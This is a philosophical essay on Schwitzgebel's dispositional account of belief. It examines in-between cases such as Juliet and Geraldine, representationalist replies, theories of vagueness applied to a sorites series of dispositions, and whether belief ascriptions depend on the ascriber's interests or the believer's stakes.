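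But Ellen hasn't learned anything new. She already knew how to use *anarquista*, and now she is thinking about it. The background therefore has to be whatever she has in mind at the time, which makes it hard to say what her degree of belief is when she isn't thinking about Spanish. Rowbottom considers a similar difficulty in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, using Schwitzgebel's character Antonio, who believes in God in some moods and scoffs in others. Rowbottom suggests that the usual convention is to give the value for a calm state. If we apply this to Ellen, her degree of belief is close to 1.

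That number doesn't fit how she speaks. Someone nearly certain of the rule should call a male anarchist *la anarquista*, but Ellen correctly says *el anarquista* in the middle of a conversation, presumably without thinking about the rule. Rowbottom could reply that she has two conflicting beliefs, as he says of Roshini, a teacher who always leaves 1 off her list of prime numbers but gives her class a definition that includes it. That may well be right about Ellen, whose case is the least convincing of the four. Many people would simply say that she believes the rule and hasn't noticed the exceptions. But if she has conflicting beliefs, the conflict explains her behavior, and the degrees of belief add very little.

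The two sides are also closer than they first seem. In his later paper, Rowbottom points out that a conditional degree of belief can be a disposition: how confident a person is disposed to be given certain information. A full list of Ellen's conditional degrees would then be part of her dispositional profile. It would omit her speech habits and feelings, and it would not single out one of the numbers as what she believes.

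Juliet is a harder test. Schwitzgebel raises two problems for the view that her beliefs shift from one situation to the next. First, the view gives her no overall attitude, for instance while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Second, she can show both attitudes at once. She might mark a black student's essay in defense of racial equality too low while agreeing with its conclusion.

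Rowbottom has a good answer to the first problem. Juliet's degree of belief may stay the same while she mows, washes dishes or sleeps, and change only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student. His answer to the second is less convincing. He says her confidence might fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice, or she might be wrong about how confident she is, since people can't reliably find this out by introspection. Both are possible, but he concedes that it is extremely difficult to tell fast shifting from an odd mixture of dispositions, and he claims only that shifting explains some cases of this kind. Because he allows moods as well as information to alter confidence, shifting seems to fit Geraldine's changes of mind about what to tell her therapist, but it doesn't fit Juliet at her desk nearly as well.

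### Storage and access

Representationalists have a different reply. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that Schwitzgebel reads too much into the metaphor of a single belief box. On their view, a mind stores its beliefs in many separate fragments, which may contradict one another, and different tasks draw on different fragments. Moore and Botterill develop the reply by sorting the cases into failures to access a belief, contradictory beliefs, and conflicts between a belief and information that never reaches consciousness.

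Their example of failed access is Konstantin's surname, which a friend can't recall. They argue that if a prompt can still bring the name back, the brain must still be storing it somewhere. Elga and Rayo draw a comparison with the phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed entries by number instead of by name. An ordinary phone book contains the same information but is of little use to someone who has a number and wants to know whose it is. Similarly, the forgetful friend can get from the surname to Konstantin but not from Konstantin to the surname. This comparison at least outlines an explanation of why a hint helps, which a list of dispositions doesn't provide.

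It is unclear when the friend's belief ends. If storage is enough for belief, he goes on believing for as long as any prompt would bring the name back, which could be decades after he last managed to say it. That answer is definite but strange. If belief also requires access, the answer is no longer definite, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that access comes in degrees. More or fewer mental systems may be able to use a stored item, and they may do so more or less easily. They say that the case is merely underspecified, and that testing when the friend can recall or recognize the name would separate the different failures. We would learn more about his memory from these tests, but not how much access belief requires.

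Geraldine is the representationalists' best example. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, she believes both that Adam smokes marijuana and that he doesn't. When her friend's daughter comes up at lunch, both beliefs become active and their conflict makes her uncomfortable. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. People tend to relieve it in whatever way is easiest, and Geraldine does so by being especially hard on her friend. Schwitzgebel included the lunch in his story without explaining it. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is right, it connects her behavior to a large body of research on how people change their minds.

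Schwitzgebel doubts that there is any value in saying that someone believes both a thing and its opposite. To make sense of the claim, we have to add that the person acts one way in some respects and another way in others, and he thinks this addition provides all the useful information. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that attributing both beliefs correctly describes something about what the mind stores and how it is organized. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel replies that a person might well store contradictory representations, but representing something is not the same as believing it. He holds that nobody can fully match the stereotypes for two opposite beliefs, any more than one person can be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert. His reply does not undermine the explanation of the lunch, since two conflicting representations might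 produce the discomfort whether or not they count as beliefs.

The representationalists disagree about Juliet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she has both a racist belief and an egalitarian one, and that her speech and conscious planning draw only on the egalitarian one. Moore and Botterill, who discuss a later version of her case that concerns beauty instead of intelligence, say that she has only one belief, along with some other state that affects her unconsciously. They compare such states with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex steer around objects that they say they cannot see.

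In blindsight, information guides behavior without reaching consciousness. This is a much better comparison for a Juliet who responds a little more warmly to certain photographs than for a Juliet who grades essays, because the grader consciously finds some students brighter than others and is consciously surprised when a black student writes well. Schwitzgebel also warns against drawing a sharp line between rational beliefs and automatic reactions, because automatic reactions often respond to evidence too. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", soon reacts to it differently without thinking. Juliet's bias is stubborn, but Schwitzgebel expects that enough exposure to brilliant black people would eventually weaken it.

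Even if psychologists found exactly what Juliet's mind stores and which tasks use it, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call the state behind her grading a belief, and Moore and Botterill might not. They would still disagree about how much a state has to do before it counts as believing. Such difficulties do not much trouble Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, because they expect a serious science of belief to make "a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". They would use the science to decide which states are beliefs, even where the results sound odd.

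Schwitzgebel concedes that representationalists can accept in-between cases, since a representation may play only part of the role that most of their theories require of a belief. He says that the "belief box" metaphor makes belief look all-or-nothing, and that this is a fault in the metaphor rather than the theory. In-between cases are therefore not the decisive reason to prefer dispositions to representations that his 2001 paper took them to be. Both sides can say that Juliet partly believes in racial equality, and representationalists can say more about why.

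## Whether "well enough" is too vague

When someone wants to know whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, Schwitzgebel describes her dispositions and declines to say yes or no. A critic could complain that a theory of belief ought to answer exactly this sort of question. As an argument, the complaint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An account of belief must settle who believes what.
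2. The phrase "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects" does not settle it.
3. Therefore the account fails.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a defender has to find fault with at least one of them.

### What an account of belief has to settle

If "settle" means giving a yes or no for every person and every proposition, the first premise sets a standard that most everyday words can't meet. Schwitzgebel thinks that when someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, a simple yes or no will do in some conversations, but the careful answer is "Well, he's five-eleven". People don't conclude from such cases that nobody is tall.

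He adds that rival theories of belief are no more definite than his. Functionalists take a belief to be whatever state has certain typical causes and effects, and a state can have only some of them. Interpretationists say that to believe something is to behave in patterns that other people can usefully explain by ascribing the belief, and behavior can fit such a pattern more or less well. Representationalists also allow for partial cases, so the strict version of the premise would rule out every leading theory. But a representationalist can hope that psychologists will one day find a natural boundary in how the mind stores information, while Schwitzgebel can't, because on his account the boundary depends on what people associate with a belief.

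Some philosophers offer a sharp boundary. Roger Clarke and Dylan Dodd have both defended the view that to believe something is to be completely certain of it. Keefe (2024) examines this view in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*. On a confidence scale from 0 to 1, it would be hard to explain why belief should begin at 0.75 and not at 0.749. A boundary at 1 isn't arbitrary in this way, since it separates having no doubt from having some.

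If belief required certainty, people would have almost no beliefs. Keefe is confident that Bern is in Switzerland, but a little less confident than she is that London is in England, and she can imagine a far-fetched conspiracy that would make her wrong about either. She would therefore believe neither. Clarke tries to avoid this result by measuring confidence only against the possibilities that a person takes seriously at the time. Someone who isn't considering conspiracies can then be certain about Bern. But Keefe replies that people consciously attend to very few possibilities at once, so Clarke has to include those they consider implicitly, and no sharp line separates these from the ones they ignore. His boundary is therefore no more precise than the one it was meant to replace.

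Dodd argues that belief requires certainty by comparing beliefs to maps. A map that shows Amsterdam to the east of Paris leaves no room for its being to the west, and he thinks that believing something likewise leaves no room for its being false. Keefe answers that a person can draw a map while exploring a hypothesis, and that the drawing doesn't determine how likely it is to be accurate. A person can therefore be less than fully committed to a belief with definite content. By the same reasoning, we can't conclude that beliefs are yes-or-no just because they involve stored representations.

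Archer (2018), in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, rejects vagueness for a different reason. Archer holds that someone who sincerely claims one thing but behaves as if the opposite were true believes what she says and also has an implicit attitude that conflicts with it. Archer adds that theories like Schwitzgebel's leave out the believer's own point of view. A belief helps explain behavior, but it is also what a person takes to be true, which Archer thinks is evident when people deliberate about what to believe or ask themselves what they believe.

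Schwitzgebel's character Ben is a good test of this. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and he realizes at once that he must take another route. He drives toward the bridge anyway on each of the next two days. He also persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning, though his new route goes right past the shop. If Ben asks himself whether the bridge is closed, he immediately answers yes, and Archer's view fits that moment well. But it is less helpful to his spouse, who wants to know what Ben will take for granted when he plans his morning. A dispositionalist could accept that a person's considered answer is an especially important part of the stereotype without accepting that it is the only part that counts.

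So the first premise is reasonable only in a weaker form, which requires an account of belief to give the right answer in clear cases and to explain why the unclear ones are unclear.

### Four sources of indefiniteness

The second premise is partly false, because the formula settles the cases at the two extremes, where a person has all of the dispositions or none of them. It also supports some comparisons. If Joe has all of the dispositions that his housemate has, and several more, then it is at least as apt to say that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge as to say that his housemate does. The formula leaves a large range of cases between the extremes unsettled, for four different reasons.

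One objection is that Schwitzgebel doesn't say how much of the stereotype a believer must match. He speaks of the "proportion" of dispositions a person has, and Rowbottom objects that a proportion makes sense only if there is a finite number of them to count. Suppose the list is endless, and Joe has infinitely many of the dispositions on it and lacks infinitely many others. If we write the list so that one he has alternates with one he lacks, the running proportion settles at a half. If we write two he has for every one he lacks, it settles at two thirds, even though the list contains the same dispositions and Joe hasn't changed. So the proportion has no definite value until someone picks a finite sample or decides how much each disposition should count.

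Another reason is that Schwitzgebel doesn't say which parts of the stereotype matter most. Kaipeng, another of his characters, has read the Stoics, can recite their arguments, and is sincerely convinced that death is not bad. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, not only because he expects pain, and he tries to put off his death in ways he can't wholly explain by duty. We could know exactly which of the dispositions Kaipeng has and still be unsure whether he believes that death is not bad, because we haven't decided whether his arguments should count for more than his trembling.

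Whether someone has a particular disposition also isn't always a yes-or-no matter, as Schwitzgebel notes. If Joe offers beer to only seven of ten thirsty guests, and no one can find a reason for the difference, it is unclear whether he is disposed to offer it. Partial excuses add to the difficulty. Suppose Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer, so he tells a guest he has no beer. His ignorance partly excuses the denial, which makes it hard to say how much the denial should count against his matching the stereotype.

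Finally, people associate somewhat different dispositions with the same belief, so whether someone counts as having it can depend on whose stereotype we use. Schwitzgebel defaults to the judgment of well-educated English speakers, but they disagree with one another, and "well-educated" is vague too.

Setting an exact threshold for "well enough" would leave other parts of the account indefinite. Even if everyone agreed that a believer must match seven tenths of the stereotype, they would still have to agree on which dispositions belong in it, how to weight them, and when a person has one of them.

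### Removing one disposition at a time

Philosophers usually study vague words with the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. A heap of sand is still a heap after you remove one grain. But if this is true at every step, a single grain is a heap too. Keefe builds such a series for belief by lowering a person's confidence very slightly at each step. We can build one for Schwitzgebel's account by removing dispositions one at a time.

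For simplicity, suppose the stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge contains exactly 1,000 dispositions. Joe-0 has all of them. Joe-1 lacks only the disposition to leave beer off the shopping list. Each later Joe lacks one more, until Joe-1000 has none. Joe-0 plainly believes that there is beer in the fridge. It also seems that one disposition can't make the difference, so that if Joe-*n* believes it, Joe-(*n*+1) does too. If we apply this principle 1,000 times, we must conclude that Joe-1000 believes it, although he wouldn't look in the fridge for beer, say that there was any there or be surprised to find the fridge empty.

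Something has gone wrong, but the series does not raise a special problem for belief, since similar series exist for "red", "tall" and "bald". The philosopher Peter Unger once accepted the drastic conclusion that nobody is tall. Keefe recommends still accepting that there are tall people, heaps and beliefs, and leaving the paradox to theories of vagueness.

Belief differs from a heap because dispositions, unlike grains of sand, aren't interchangeable. Joe might lose hundreds of marginal dispositions before anyone hesitates to call him a believer, but people will have doubts within a few steps if he starts by losing the dispositions to look in the fridge, to say yes when asked and to be surprised by an empty shelf. So there isn't even a rough number of missing dispositions at which belief begins to fail. Schwitzgebel describes the cases between full match and no match as a "multidimensional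 spectrum".

Three well-known theories of vagueness treat the series differently. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that the principle is false. On their view, some Joe is the last believer, perhaps Joe-412, and Joe-413 is not a believer, but nobody can find out where the line falls. This keeps ordinary logic intact. A dispositionalist could accept this view and still hold that Joe's dispositions fix what he believes, since the hidden fact would be about the exact meaning of "believes", not about a record in Joe's head. But the dispositionalist would have to give up the idea that Juliet is really in between. She would either believe in racial equality or not, and nobody would know which. It is also hard to see how people's loose habits of talking about belief could have set a boundary between Joe-412 and Joe-413.

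Supervaluationists, including Keefe, consider all the ways we could make a vague word precise without misusing it. One might put the last believer at Joe-300, another at Joe-500. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these ways, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So "Joe-0 believes" is true, "Joe-1000 believes" is false, and "Joe-400 believes" is neither, which is close to what Schwitzgebel wants to say about in-between cases. The principle that one disposition never makes a difference is false, because every precise version of the word has a last believer, although no particular Joe is the last believer on all versions.

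Oddly, this solution makes "Juliet believes in racial equality or she doesn't" true, because one half or the other is true on each precise version, even though neither half is true on all of them. Schwitzgebel says in a note that he finds it convenient to drop the law of excluded middle, on which every sentence of the form "P or not P" is true. He would have to restore the law if he adopted supervaluationism, though he isn't strongly attached to either policy. He thinks we should choose a logic to suit the subject matter.

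Degree theorists say that "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. This degree of truth is different from Joe's degree of confidence. Each step in the series lowers the degree of truth a little, so the principle is almost true at every step, but the small losses add up. This explains well why the principle is so tempting. But the theory replaces one sharp line with many, because it must now be a fact that the sentence is true of Joe-400 to degree 0.61 and not 0.62. A degree theorist also has to place every case on a single scale, and there may be no answer to whether Juliet is further from believing in racial equality than Ben is from believing that the bridge is closed.

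Replacing exact numbers with ranges doesn't solve the problem. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* criticizes a popular model of confidence that uses ranges, because their endpoints are still perfectly precise. It concludes that sometimes no description of a person's state of belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. The paper is about confidence, but ranges for degrees of truth would have precise endpoints too.

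Schwitzgebel doesn't need to choose among these theories. He suggests that readers who insist every statement is true or false can count only clear believers as believing. Then it is false that Juliet believes in racial equality, false that she believes the opposite, and true that she is in between. He admits that the problem recurs, because some people will fall between clearly believing and being in between. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and none of the three theories handles it easily.

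### Two profiles

Brian Weatherson has objected that no plausible theory of vagueness supports a fuzzy threshold between degrees of confidence that amount to belief and those that don't. *On the Arbitrariness Objection to the Threshold View* (2017) replies to Weatherson and restates the threshold view so that the threshold can be fuzzy whichever theory of vagueness is correct. Even if this reply succeeds, a single fuzzy threshold would be too simple for Schwitzgebel's account, as some arithmetic shows.

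As an illustration, we can score two people, A and B, from 0 to 1 on how well they fit the stereotype in speech, action and inference. Schwitzgebel doesn't score anybody and would probably distrust the exercise. A, who resembles Kaipeng, gets 1.0 for speech, 0.2 for action and 0.6 for inference. B gets 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. B is a little like a driver in Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper who knows exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but couldn't put it into words. Each person's total is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights that add up to 1, and anyone with a total of at least 0.6 counts as a believer.

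| Weights (speech, action, inference) | A's total | B's total | Who believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.60 | Both, just barely |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 | Only A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.72 | Only B |

A, B and the threshold stay the same from row to row, so people can agree on the marks and the threshold and still disagree about who believes. A's total minus B's is 0.7 times the weight of speech minus 0.7 times the weight of action. Inference drops out because A and B have the same mark for it, so A scores higher than B exactly when speech weighs more than action.

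Blurring the threshold doesn't capture this. If totals between 0.55 and 0.65 count as borderline, both people are borderline with equal weights. But in the second row A is clearly a believer and B clearly isn't, and in the third row the reverse is true. To keep both of them borderline throughout, the zone would have to stretch from 0.44 to 0.76. It would then include someone who scores 0.7 for everything, and whose total is therefore 0.7 on any weighting. That person's case is quite different from A's, because giving more weight to speech or action couldn't change the verdict.

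If A matches the stereotype better than B on a single scale, no threshold can make B a believer and A not. Changing how much each disposition counts can do this, because it can put B above A.

The example also raises a problem for each theory of vagueness. An epistemicist must say that one set of weights is correct and that nobody can know which. A degree theorist needs the weights before giving "A believes" any degree of truth. A supervaluationist can treat every reasonable set of weights as one way of making "believes" precise, which seems the best fit with Schwitzgebel's account. If the weights in all three rows are reasonable, "A believes" and "B believes" are then both neither true nor false. But with the threshold fixed at 0.6, every possible weighting puts at least one of them at or above it. So "At least one of these two people believes it" is true, though neither "A believes" nor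 "B believes" is true. Supervaluationists are used to such results, but most people would find it strange to hear this about two acquaintances.

Philosophers of belief disagree about these weights. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* points out that to decide what conflicted people believe, we have to decide whether belief is tied mainly to action or to speech. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler give nearly all the weight to what a person thoughtfully judges, so on their view A believes and B probably doesn't. Gendler calls the conflicting automatic responses "aliefs". David Hunter, in a manuscript that Schwitzgebel discusses, takes believing something to be a readiness to act in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true, and he allows that people can be alienated from their own beliefs and judge them false. He would be more inclined to say that B believes and A doesn't.

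Schwitzgebel thinks each side leaves out something important. If only considered judgment counts, Juliet's colleagues can hear what she believes and learn nothing about how she will treat them. Counting only everyday conduct is also hard to accept, because her arguments and reflective conclusions would then have no bearing on what she believes. He does favor some weightings over others, though. His later paper *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* maintains that endorsing a claim is not enough for fully believing it, and that a believer must also "walk the walk". That rules out weightings on which only speech counts, but it leaves many others, and who gets to choose among them is a separate problem.

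### Vague but useful

Schwitzgebel's main reply to the charge of vagueness is that vague descriptions can be very useful. Commuters plan around the rule that traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows at about five o'clock on weekdays, though nobody could list all the exceptions. Descriptions of character are useful too, even though some people, like Villia, fit them only in part. Schwitzgebel even counts the vagueness of "believes" as an advantage, because it lets people adapt the word to what they need to know.

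The reply works for ordinary conversation, because the speaker can add details when a simple "she believes it" would mislead, as with the man who is five foot eleven. The claim that the vagueness is an advantage is less convincing. A speaker and a listener who weight the dispositions differently may misunderstand each other without noticing. A guest who hears that Joe "believes" there is beer in the fridge will expect him to offer some, while the speaker may only have meant that Joe would say so in a quiz.

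His other reply is that clear cases stay clear, and arithmetic supports this. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest mark or higher than its highest. So if the threshold is 0.6, then on any weighting someone who scores 0.9 for speech, 0.8 for action and 0.7 for inference passes, and someone who scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 fails. Disagreement about weights matters only for people whose marks fall on both sides of the threshold. In most people's beliefs about where they live or what day it is, speech, action and inference go together. Schwitzgebel says that talk of beliefs is useful because people with some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have many of the others. If he is right, the original argument fails, because its first premise is true only of clear cases and its second premise is false of them.

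The reply depends on people's speech usually matching their actions. In a population where the two regularly conflicted, there would be few clear believers, however well we understood the word "belief". It would then be more useful to report what people said and what they did separately.

### Theories that need a yes or no

In conversation a speaker can replace "believes" with a longer description. This is harder in a philosophical theory that uses belief to define something else. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Ben's wife might say to him, "You know the bridge is closed", and she would seem to be right. But if Ben is in between believing and not believing it, does he know it?

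Schwitzgebel answers that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, and that knowledge doesn't require clear-cut belief. He takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief to be a tendency. Ben is able to recall the closure and use that information, but he doesn't reliably tend to. Schwitzgebel got this idea from Hunter, and he reports that his research with Blake Myers-Schulz suggests that other people share his intuitions about such cases. He acknowledges evidence against this view. When Ben sees the bridge, he may well say that he *forgot* it was closed, and it is odd to say that someone has forgotten what he knows. The distinction doesn't remove the vagueness either, because it doesn't specify how easily Ben must be able to recall the email before he counts as having the capacity.

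A more cautious option is to keep the rule that knowledge requires belief and let knowledge be as vague as belief. A supervaluationist can do this by making both words precise together, so that "If Ben knows it, he believes it" is true on every precise version even when "Ben knows it" isn't. This saves the general principle but doesn't tell epistemologists what to say about Ben, and they rely heavily on verdicts about particular cases. Definitions of lying, which commonly mention what the speaker believes, face a similar difficulty.

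Theories of good reasoning also start from beliefs. The preface paradox, which Keefe discusses, is a familiar counterexample to the natural idea that if a person rationally believes several things, it is rational to believe whatever follows from them. Annie has written a carefully researched book and believes every claim in it. Because she knows she is fallible, she also believes that at least one of the claims is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems perfectly rational. Suppose for illustration that the book makes 300 claims, that she is 99 percent confident of each, and that errors in different claims are independent. The probability that all the claims are true is then 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

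On these figures Annie should be about 95 percent confident that at least one claim is false, so the paradox would arise even with a sharp threshold of 0.9, and vagueness doesn't cause it. Keefe concludes that rational people need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. She compares Annie's situation to a sorites series, in which a few steps are harmless but a great many are not. Annie can safely reason from three of her claims combined, but not from all 300. In *Vague beliefs and reasoning* (2026), Keefe goes on to argue that recognizing vague beliefs helps to explain how people ought to reason. Her approach is promising for the preface paradox, where the only question is how confident Annie is. It is less clear how it would apply to Kaipeng, because he can reason flawlessly from the premise that death is not bad, yet it is doubtful whether he believes it.

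## Whether belief depends on the ascriber's interests

If several ways of weighting the dispositions in a stereotype are reasonable, Schwitzgebel lets the context of the conversation determine which one applies when somebody says "she believes it". In Schwitzgebel's example, a child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it. She isn't sure what Pilgrims were, and thinks they may have been religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. So she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620, and she may picture the wrong sort of people coming ashore. People discussing how she will do on a quiz about dates might well say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, though in other conversations they wouldn't.

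This seems to make what the child believes depend on what other people are talking about, but Schwitzgebel denies "that the mental state of the child varies with context". On his view, the child has some of the dispositions in the stereotype and lacks others, whoever is talking about her. Only the best way to describe her depends on "the practical demands of the moment".

But his definition of belief requires an "appropriate" match, and that standard varies with context. If it varies while the child stays the same, it looks as though she could believe something in one conversation and not in the next. Whether this contradicts his denial depends on what exactly the context changes. There are four possibilities:

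- On the aptness reading, context changes only whether "she believes it" is a good way to describe her.
- On the content reading, the word "believes" sets different conditions in different conversations, much as "tall" does when people talk about jockeys and about basketball players.
- On the ascriber's-interests reading, "believes" sets the same condition throughout, but the interests of the people talking help to determine whether the child meets it.
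- On the subject's-stakes reading, what the child herself stands to gain or lose helps to determine whether she believes it.

To test them, suppose two teachers know all the child's dispositions. Ms. Ruiz, who runs the quiz, says the child believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. Mr. Hale, who is directing a class play about the landing, says the child doesn't, because she might turn up dressed as a warrior. We can ask whether the teachers disagree, whether Hale can report what Ruiz said by repeating her words, and whether the child would have believed it if nobody had cared.

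### Apt descriptions and loose talk

The Pilgrims passage supports the aptness reading most directly. In it, Schwitzgebel discusses how accurate or apt it is to *describe* someone as believing something, and he suggests that philosophers waver over puzzling cases partly because they ignore the context of the description.

On this reading, the teachers use "believes" in the same sense, so they contradict each other, and Hale can report what Ruiz said by repeating her words. But they don't disagree about anything the child would do, think or feel. Each has chosen a short description that suits the task at hand. The child would have been in exactly the same condition if nobody had cared, because other people's interests affect only what it is helpful to say about her.

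It is less clear whether either teacher says something true. If the child is in between believing and not believing, neither sentence is simply true, though both teachers seem to speak properly. People often speak properly without speaking strictly, as when somebody says at 2.58 that it is three o'clock. Moss connects belief with this kind of talk in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019), which is about confidence, but the idea can be extended to the Pilgrims case. Ruiz rounds the child's partial match up to a belief because the missing parts won't matter in the quiz, and Hale rounds it down. If Hale challenged Ruiz, Ruiz would probably retreat and say, "All right, she knows the date," just as people who say it is three o'clock retreat when someone needs the exact time.

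The comparison is imperfect because a clock gives an exact time we can fall back on. If strictly believing something meant having every disposition in the stereotype, hardly anyone would strictly believe anything. The same problem arises if belief requires certainty. Schwitzgebel would do better to say that the exact truth is the child's whole dispositional profile, and that "she believes it" is a more or less apt summary of that profile. This fits the case of the two teachers, but it is awkward as a definition of belief, which should specify when the summary is true.

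The teachers could still disagree. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, treats vagueness as literal indecision about where to draw lines, and holds that assertions can constrain people's plans as well as their view of the facts. If Ruiz and Hale had to fill in a single report card with one box for what the child believes, they could agree about every fact and still disagree about what to write. While they are working separately on a quiz and a play, they have no joint decision to make.

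### A word that changes its content

On the content reading, "believes" requires the dispositions that matter in a quiz when Ruiz uses the word, and some that matter on stage when Hale uses it. So both teachers are right, and they don't really disagree, just as a jockey's trainer who calls a man of five foot eleven tall doesn't really disagree with a basketball coach who says he isn't.

This reading reconciles Schwitzgebel's definition with his denial, because what counts as an appropriate match varies with the word's content while the child's mental state stays the same. It also fits his footnote about relativism, where he allows that two speakers with different stereotypes in mind could both be right.

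The view that the content of "same belief" depends on what speakers care about also fits another of Schwitzgebel's examples. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, which nobody on either planet can tell from water. Wayne lives on Earth and Dwayne, his duplicate, on Twin Earth. Many philosophers say that Wayne has beliefs about water and that Dwayne has beliefs only about the other chemical. Schwitzgebel supposes that both men are engineers on large water-treatment projects and that a miracle switches them. Wayne's colleagues might wonder whether Dwayne can carry on with the work, and it seems right to tell them not to worry, because his opinions about water treatment are exactly the same as Wayne's. The colleagues care about the dispositions that the two men share. When philosophers care about which substance each man's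 words refer to, they are inclined to say that the beliefs differ. On this view, both verdicts can be true.

Reports of what other people say about belief are harder to explain on this reading. If Ruiz says "I am tired", Hale can't report this by saying "Ruiz says that I am tired", because "I" changes its reference with the speaker. If "believes" also changed with the speaker, we would expect similar trouble, yet people repeat one another's remarks about belief without asking why they were made. A defender can answer that people also repeat remarks containing "tall" freely, and that most speakers share roughly the same standards. Hale's reply, "No, she doesn't", is a more serious problem. He speaks as if Ruiz had made a mistake, but on this reading she has said something true that has no bearing on his play. The argument would probably stop, though, once each of them learned what the other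 was doing, as we would expect if they had been talking past each other.

The content reading does well on the last test. Suppose Ruiz says, "She would have believed it even if nobody had cared." Ruiz's interest in the quiz sets the standard for "believed," but the child would have met that standard anyway, because whether she meets it depends on her own dispositions.

Schwitzgebel's comments on the Pilgrims favor the aptness reading, but his definition is easier to defend on the content reading. On both readings, what goes on in the child doesn't depend on the ascriber.

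### "Significant to whom?"

Delia Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, developed a theory of vague words that gives interests a larger role. She proposes that "John is tall" means that John has significantly more height than is typical. In symbols, roughly:

John is tall if and only if *h*(John) !> *n*

Here *h* gives a person's height, *n* is the norm, and "!>" means "is significantly greater than". Whether a difference is significant depends on both its size and people's interests. So John could stop being tall just because people's interests changed, even if nobody's height changed and "tall" still expressed the same property.

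To explain significance, Graff describes making coffee while a small child watches. The child points out that a few grains have spilled from the scoop and wonders why nobody replaces them. Graff would tell her that the two amounts are the same for present purposes. They differ, but distinguishing them is more trouble than it is worth.

We can extend this to belief by saying that someone believes something as long as any shortfall from the stereotype is insignificant. For Ruiz's purposes, the child is the same as a classmate who has read a whole book about the Pilgrims, because no question on the quiz will distinguish them. Hale has a good reason to distinguish them. So the child believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 given Ruiz's interests, but not given Hale's.

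The theory has an attractive answer to the puzzle about the thousand Joes, each with one disposition fewer than the last. When we compare Joe-412 with Joe-413, the similarity between them becomes salient, and distinguishing them isn't worth the trouble. So if either is a believer, both are. The line falls elsewhere in the series, and if we look there, it moves again, so that it "can never be where we are looking", as Graff puts it. This is a better explanation of why each step seems harmless than the bare claim that there is a line nobody can find. But Graff agrees with the epistemicists that there always is a line. She attributes our hesitation over borderline cases mostly to ignorance, including ignorance of our own interests, so she would not accept that the child is really in between.

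Graff raises the question "significant to whom?" but mostly sets it aside. If each teacher means "significant to me", they attribute different properties to the child, and Hale can't safely repeat Ruiz's words. This is the content reading again. If the teachers are in one conversation and their joint interests count, they do disagree, and Hale can repeat Ruiz's words without changing their meaning. Graff observes that an outsider who hears such a dispute may say there is no fact of the matter, because people are reluctant to give one party's interests special weight.

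This reading does badly on the last test. If nobody had any interests, no difference would be significant to anyone, and it is hard to say whether the child would have the belief. It is also troubling that, in a less extreme case, Hale could cancel the play and the child, asleep at home, might come to believe that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 as a result. Some properties do change this way. For example, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth in another city. Belief doesn't seem to change this way, and Schwitzgebel's denial appears to be aimed at the suggestion that it does.

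The theory also faces objections as an account of ordinary vague words. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticizes both Graff's view that a word's content stays fixed while the truth of what people say changes, and the rival view that the content changes. Graff warns that her analysis suits adjectives better than nouns such as "heap", because an adjective comes with a dimension, like height or cost, along which things vary. A belief stereotype has many dimensions, and changing their weights can reverse who matches better, as the calculation with A and B showed. Interests would therefore have to determine the weights as well as which differences are significant.

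### What the believer stands to lose

Philosophers who write about stakes and belief usually mean the believer's stakes, not the ascriber's. Suppose the child is 95 percent confident of the date. In an ordinary round of the quiz, a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and passing scores nothing. Her expected score from answering is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9, so she answers. In the final, a wrong answer loses 100 points, which lowers her expected score from answering to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so she passes.

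Brian Weatherson proposed in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (2005) that, roughly, a person believes something if taking it as given would not change their preferences among the options that matter to them. In the ordinary round, the child prefers to answer, and taking the date as given would not change that. In the final, she prefers to pass, but she would prefer to answer if she took the date as given. On Weatherson's proposal, she therefore has the belief about the date in the ordinary round but not in the final, even though her confidence is the same in both.

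Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder objected to proposals of this kind in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014), arguing that a rational person doesn't stop believing something merely because the stakes have changed. On their account, believing something involves a disposition to treat it as true in one's reasoning, and high stakes can override this disposition. The child in the final would still have the disposition, though it doesn't show.

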